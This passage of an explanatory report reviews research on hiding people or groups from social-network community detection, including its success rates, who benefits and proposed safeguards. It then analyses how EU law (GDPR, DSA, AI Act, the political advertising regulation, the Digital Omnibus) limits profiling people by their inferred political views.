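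Waniek and colleagues tested their methods on the networks behind three terrorist attacks, on parts of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and on artificial networks. They report that simple, coordinated changes can help a community avoid detection, and that very few changes could disguise the leading position of Mohamed Atta, a ringleader of the September 11 attacks. *Hide and Seek* (Mittal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2021) presents a newer method that hid groups from six widely used algorithms and outperformed four earlier approaches on artificial networks and seven real ones.

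### Hiding one member

Bernini and colleagues set the narrower goal of separating one person from a community while changing as little as possible. In their main tests, an attempt succeeded if the overlap between the person's old and new communities was no more than 0.5, where 1 means identical. If both communities had 100 other members, someone could count as hidden while still grouped with 50 of the same people.

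They used one detection algorithm to train a model to choose the changes, then tested the model on that algorithm and two others. The five networks ranged in size from the karate club to a Facebook network of 6,386 people. The table shows the success rates on the Facebook network at the largest number of changes they allowed.

| Detection algorithm | Trained model | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
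| Greedy modularity, used in training | 45.0% | 36.3% |
| Louvain | 66.3% | 63.6% |
| Walktrap, based on random walks | 36.0% | 33.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, so the model was not clearly better than random changes against the two algorithms it had not trained on. It had a clearer advantage on some smaller networks. Random changes may have worked so well against Louvain partly because Louvain can group people differently each time it runs. Rerunning Louvain on the unchanged network would show how often people appear hidden because of this variation alone.

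The changes also demand a lot from the user. On the Facebook network, the largest budget was about 68 added or removed links, as many as the average person had friends. Few people would change that many links for a 36% to 66% chance of success.

Loi, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Overlapping Community Detection via Proxy Node Injection*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because they put each person in only one community. People may belong to a family, a workplace and a church at once. When an algorithm allows several communities, joining a new one doesn't remove a person from the old one, and simple strategies that had worked before mostly failed.

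Their method also lets the user control some additional accounts. They tested it on five networks, including Wikipedia administrator elections and scientists who write papers together. The score combined the success rate with how well the rest of the community structure was preserved. Against the algorithm used in training, the method generally did better than simpler strategies. Against an algorithm not used in training, its best version scored 64% on the scientists' network, while no simpler strategy exceeded 18%. But on the Wikipedia network with the most changes allowed, a simple strategy scored 79% and the best version of the trained method only 62%. They could not complete even preliminary tests on the Facebook network in a reasonable time, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on large platforms.

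### Who benefits from hiding

These methods could protect an activist from a government or help organised harassers avoid moderators. Harassers may find them easier to use because they can coordinate their changes and abandon accounts they do not need, while activists would have to cut real friendships or persuade strangers to connect with them. Creating extra accounts may also break a platform's rules and make a harmless user look like part of a fake network.

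However, a platform has evidence that outsiders lack, such as login records, the timing of posts, and earlier versions of the friendship graph, so it may notice someone who suddenly replaces dozens of links. Hiding is therefore more likely to fool an outside analyst with a single copy of the public links than to fool the platform's own investigators. This helps activists who mainly worry about a contractor collecting public data, if the contractor doesn't also read their posts or know which groups they have joined.

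Success also depends on which algorithm the observer runs, which users usually cannot find out. Bernini and colleagues suggest that users look for indirect signs, such as no longer receiving advertisements aimed at the community. But advertisers and police may use different algorithms, so someone who stops receiving the advertisements may still be identified by police as a member.

When one user tries to hide from community detection, other people can be affected without knowing it. Bernini and colleagues consider it unlikely but possible that one user's changes would push someone else into the community the user is leaving. Loi and colleagues warn that hiding one user can change how an algorithm groups the user's neighbours. If investigators are mapping associates, the new link itself could cause problems for someone who accepts a friend request from a member of a watched movement. Two people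 who hide separately can also undo each other's efforts if they share many contacts.

### Safeguards and who could apply them

Bernini and colleagues recommend that a platform assess the effects of a hiding feature before offering it. The platform could restrict which links users may change, or check afterwards that nobody has ended up in a community by accident. Loi and colleagues propose access controls, monitoring for unusual activity, and transparent policies.

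Only the platform could apply most of these safeguards, because it has the full network and can see everyone's changes. Both teams have published their code, and the safeguards would not restrict someone who runs it on data collected elsewhere. Access controls would create another risk. To decide who may hide, the platform would have to record who had asked to leave which community, and a government could demand that list.

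A platform willing to offer a community-hiding feature could protect people more simply by leaving them out of its own community detection and letting them hide their friend lists from outsiders. Neither measure would require anyone to drop a friend. Changing links is most useful when the platform refuses to help, but in that case nobody is applying the proposed safeguards.

Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries could misuse their method and hope it will encourage work on detection algorithms that are harder to fool. Such algorithms would help moderators find harassers who hide their connections, but would equally help a government find activists who do the same.

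## European limits on profiling by political views and other sensitive traits

Laws can require platforms to protect people who have no practical way to hide their links. The European Union has some of the world's strictest rules on profiling, although they do not mention community detection by name.

Suppose Lena lives in the EU and has never mentioned her politics online. A platform's algorithm places her in a densely linked community where most members whose politics are known support party A, so the platform labels her a probable A supporter. It might then show her party A's advertisements, rank her posts lower, or give her name to a campaign or the police. Different rules apply to each.

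### The label itself

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers information about any identifiable person. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their interests, behaviour or movements. An organisation needs a legal ground to profile someone, such as consent, a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh.

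Article 9 adds a stricter rule for special categories of data, including data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, and data about health or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of them. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, and laws that permit the processing for research or a substantial public interest. A political party may also keep data on its own members and regular contacts.

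Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, make it hard for the platform to argue that it has no data on Lena's opinions, only a list of her friends and a guess.

### Traits that data reveal indirectly

The first case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the official's partner. Readers could use that name, which is not sensitive in itself, to work out the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special category data.

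The Lithuanian judges had also asked about political opinions, but the ruling mentions only sexual orientation. Its reasoning applies at least as well to political opinions. The GDPR protects data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "revealing" includes what someone can deduce or find by cross-referencing. It also held that "concerning" is equally broad, which was the harder question.

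The second case began when Germany's competition authority objected to Facebook combining people's accounts with records of the other websites and apps they used. In its 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU rejected several arguments that a platform might make about Lena. The prohibition applies whatever the platform's purpose and whether or not the revealed information is correct, so the platform can't defend a political label by pointing out that it is often wrong. It also protects people who don't use the network, which would include anyone with a shadow profile.

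The exception for public data covers only the person who published it, so it would not cover Lena's politics even if her ten friends had all made theirs public. Her own clicks on a "Like" button would count as public only if she had knowingly chosen to show them to an unlimited number of people.

Accepting a platform's terms of use would not be enough to permit profiling by sensitive traits. The Court of Justice of the EU doubted that a social network needed personalised content, since the company could offer an equivalent service without it. A user could give explicit consent, but a dominant platform would have to prove that the consent was freely given, according to the ruling in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

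In *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, a note on the Lithuanian case, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis warns companies that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, because they must also look for proxies and inferences. Membership of a detected community is such a proxy when most of its members share a political view.

### How strong does the inference have to be?

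Almost any fact about a person slightly changes the odds that they have some sensitive trait. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, asks where the "natural stopping point" of the Court's reasoning lies. In the earlier calculation, one friend who supports party A makes it 70% likely that Lena does too, while her ten friends together make it 99.4%. An inference at 99.4% looks like it reveals her opinion, but one at 70% is closer to a guess.

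The Court has not set a numerical threshold for how probable an inference about a sensitive trait must be. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that an order for medicine can reveal health data even if it is only probable that the customer is the patient, which suggests a fairly low threshold. The Court had already ruled out a test based on the company's aims, such as whether it was trying to learn about politics.

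Under the German judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, this could make it unlawful to store a friendship graph without everyone's explicit consent, because some links will reveal somebody's religion or politics. Regulators do not appear to have gone that far, so Lena's label is much harder to defend legally than the graph it came from.

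### Lowering her posts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. For decisions that use special category data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and laws serving a substantial public interest. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. A company that sold political risk scores could therefore be liable even if its clients made the final decisions.

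It is less clear whether ranking someone's posts lower affects them enough for Article 22 to apply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. The guidelines do not rule out that a recommender system's choice of content is an Article 22 decision, especially when it can have serious consequences for individuals. A politician or a journalist could probably show such consequences more easily than Lena could.

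In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher whose account X had made harder to find. The court found that X had not properly explained the restriction, and that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied because he used the account for his work.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes or demotes a user's content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must tell the user why and say whether it used automated tools. Users can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision is not binding.

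In September 2021, Facebook removed some of the Querdenken movement's accounts and groups for breaking its rules. If it did so again, it would have to explain the removal to their owners. But this duty depends on the reason for the restriction. A platform that ranked a community's posts lower because of their predicted quality, without alleging any violation, could argue that this was ordinary ranking. Its terms of use would then only have to describe the main factors behind its recommendations, which would not tell a user that her posts were ranked lower because of her friends.

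The largest platforms must also offer recommendations that are not based on profiling. The EDPB adds that they should present this option fairly and, while a user has it on, stop collecting data to profile that user for recommendations. The option changes what Lena sees, but not how the platform ranks her posts for everybody else.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights and elections. A ranking system that penalised one political community could be such a risk. The EDPB considers that a platform that identified a systemic risk would probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. But the duty to reduce these risks may also encourage platforms to analyse networks more closely, because finding a covert influence campaign requires looking at who coordinates with whom.

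### Advertising to her

The DSA also bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. The EDPB confirms that the ban applies even where the GDPR would allow the processing, so the platform could not target Lena by her predicted politics even if she consented. Transition Pathways' *Digital Services Act* puts the maximum fine for violations at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

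An advertiser can reach much the same audience without profiling anyone. Zard, Goga and colleagues call this contextual micro-targeting in their *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 3/2025*. A seller of health supplements can place advertisements on videos about coping with depression, and a campaign can choose YouTube channels for Christian, Muslim or Jewish viewers and write a divisive message for each group. Neither advertiser processes data about individuals, so both may fall outside Article 9 and the DSA's ban. Generative AI makes it easier to compile long lists of suitable channels.

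The same researchers found that political advertisements on YouTube appeared more often beside conspiracy videos than beside other videos. They also found that when users had turned off personalisation, YouTube's explanations for the advertisements mentioned only age and general location, even though the users' search terms had triggered them. The researchers want the rules to cover any attempt to estimate a person's association with a trait, whatever data it uses. That would close the gap, but it could also stop a depression charity from advertising beside a video about depression.

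### The political advertising regulation

A separate law, Regulation 2024/900, has applied to political advertising since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of a law. Sponsors have to label their advertisements and disclose who paid for them. Online, they may use personal data to target or deliver an advertisement only under these conditions:

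- the organisation responsible collected the data from the person concerned;
- that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent;
- the targeting does not involve profiling with special category data.

Targeting Lena would fail all three, because the information came largely from her friends, she has not agreed to anything, and the label is a political opinion. Cambridge Analytica's use of data collected through people's friends would fail for the same reasons. Parties can still send newsletters to members and subscribers, provided they do not use personal data to choose which of them receive one.

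Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered advertisements about social issues. Google objected to the broad definition of political advertising, and Meta objected to requirements it called unworkable. Parties and candidates can still post on these platforms without paying, but the reach of those posts depends on the ranking system, where the law is weaker.

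### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Four of them come close to Lena's case, but each has narrow conditions.

| Prohibited practice | Main conditions | Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, change what they do, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Might cover a deceptive campaign that used the label, but not the label itself |
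| Social scoring | A system rates people or groups over time by their behaviour or by known or predicted characteristics, and this leads to worse treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context | Might apply if the label cost her a job or a flat |
| Predicting crime | A system assesses the risk that someone will commit an offence solely from profiling or personality traits | Would apply if police scored her only by her contacts, but not if the system supported an assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime |
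| Biometric categorisation | A system uses faces or other biometric data to deduce traits such as political opinions or religion | Would not apply, because friendships are not biometric data |

The EU's AI Act bans inferring political views from a photograph but not from a friend list. It classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight, but it exempts tools that only help with a campaign's internal organisation. A tool that lists probable supporters might fall into either category.

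### Groups, security services and researchers

The GDPR protects individuals, so it may not cover a label that names nobody. If the platform marked a whole forum as "party A territory" and recommended it less often, every member would lose part of their audience, but the platform might do so without processing any member's data. If it then used the forum's label to score Lena's account, the GDPR would apply. The AI Act's ban on social scoring mentions groups, but it applies only when there is both a score and unfair treatment.

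A campaign could receive a list of account codes with a political party beside each one, while only the platform knows whose codes they are. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 that pseudonymised data like this is personal data in some circumstances. Whether the campaign itself has to comply with data protection law may depend on how easily it could identify the people.

The GDPR does not cover national security, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for it. Police forces follow a separate directive, which lets them process data about political opinions when this is strictly necessary and either a law authorises it or people have made the data public themselves. If a European agency monitored its critics as the US immigration agency has, the rules would depend on whether it was a police force or an intelligence service. Both would still have to respect constitutional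 and human rights law. The DSA would offer little protection because it regulates platforms, not officials who read public posts.

The GDPR has a research exception for special category data, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. National rules differ, so a study like the one that sorted American retweeters by politics might be easier to do in one member state than another. The exception can also be abused, because political campaigns can use a dataset of political labels made for research. The GDPR restricts such reuse, but the restriction can't be enforced unless someone notices the reuse.

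### Enforcement so far

No published decision appears to concern a political label derived from community detection. The closest case involved Austria's postal service, which used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people might favour and sold addresses for targeted advertising. The Austrian data protection authority fined it €18 million in 2019. A court annulled the fine in 2020 on procedural grounds, but the Court of Justice rejected similar grounds in another company's case in 2023.

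One man sued the postal service for €1,000, saying he was offended that it had linked him to a political party. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not automatically entitle someone to compensation. He had to prove that he had suffered harm, though the harm did not have to be serious. This requirement makes compensation much harder to get for someone like Lena, who may never learn of her label.

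Other decisions treat membership of a group as a sensitive trait. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers, partly because using Grindr reveals something about a person's sexual orientation. In 2026, authorities imposed a record fine on a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive Grindr data, according to a headline on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page.

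The European Commission also broke the rules when it ran ads on X in 2023 promoting a proposed law against child abuse material. The ads targeted Dutch users but excluded people interested in topics such as Brexit, certain right-wing politicians and Christianity. After a complaint from the privacy group noyb, the EU's data protection supervisor found in December 2024 that the Commission had unlawfully processed sensitive data, and issued a reprimand but no fine.

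Complaints under the DSA have sometimes worked without a fine. In June 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, after civil society organisations argued that these groups could reveal traits such as politics or religion and the Commission asked the company for information. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Outsiders need advertising archives and data access to find out whether a platform is profiling people illegally.

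### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. An early leaked draft would have limited special protection to data that reveal a trait directly. This change would have undone much of the two rulings and left Lena's label outside Article 9. The Commission dropped the change before publication, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

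The published proposal would still have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information that one organisation could link to people would not automatically have counted as personal data for another. A campaign holding coded accounts and party labels could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. National governments resisted the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text that dropped it, along with changes to the rules on automated decisions and the definition of scientific research.

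EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data but allows some use of sensitive data for training AI, with safeguards. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position, so none of these GDPR changes is law yet.

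According to a Council of the EU discussion paper, the AI exception proposed by the Commission would apply only when a developer does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the material anyway. A model trained to predict political leaning would not qualify, but a general language model whose training data happened to include political posts might. Somebody could later ask that model to guess a particular person's politics. The exception should not cover this new, deliberate act, but it would be much harder to detect than a purpose-built classifier.

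### Too strict or too weak?

Both sides dislike the compromise. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Sweden's main business federation, complains that the package has moved in completely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames an enforcement culture that resists any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data. It also regrets that governments dropped a plan to let a body other than the EDPB interpret part of the definition. By contrast, noyb's *AI* (2026) says the governments' position is "creating massive loopholes for AI".

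The argument that the rules are too strict is most convincing for moderation. A platform looking for a violent extremist network will almost inevitably process data that reveal political opinions, and the members are unlikely to consent. In a summary of responses to its draft guidelines, the EDPB (2026) notes support for its view that a legitimate interest can justify voluntary searches for illegal content. But that is only the ordinary legal ground, and the platform would also need an exception under Article 9. It could perhaps argue that the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks serves a substantial public interest. Until a court rules on this, a cautious platform might avoid network analysis even where it would protect people from harassment.

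The persuasion experiments found that personal data made messages only slightly more effective, so a ban on political profiling should do little harm to an honest campaign. Losing Google and Meta as advertising outlets may harm it far more, especially if it is run by a new party with few followers. The regulation permits untargeted political advertisements, but the companies chose not to sell them.

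Critics who find the rules too weak can point to contextual targeting, ranking and the security exemptions, which the Omnibus would not fix. Five of the 33 responses to the EDPB's consultation came from non-governmental organisations, which wanted stricter limits on profiling and surveillance technology. Eighteen came from companies and business associations, which focused on practical matters such as automated decisions and advertising restrictions. Existing rules would prohibit most uses of Lena's label by a platform or a campaign. But she won't know to ask a company for her data unless she suspects that it has a file on her, and the authorities have rarely looked for such labels unprompted.
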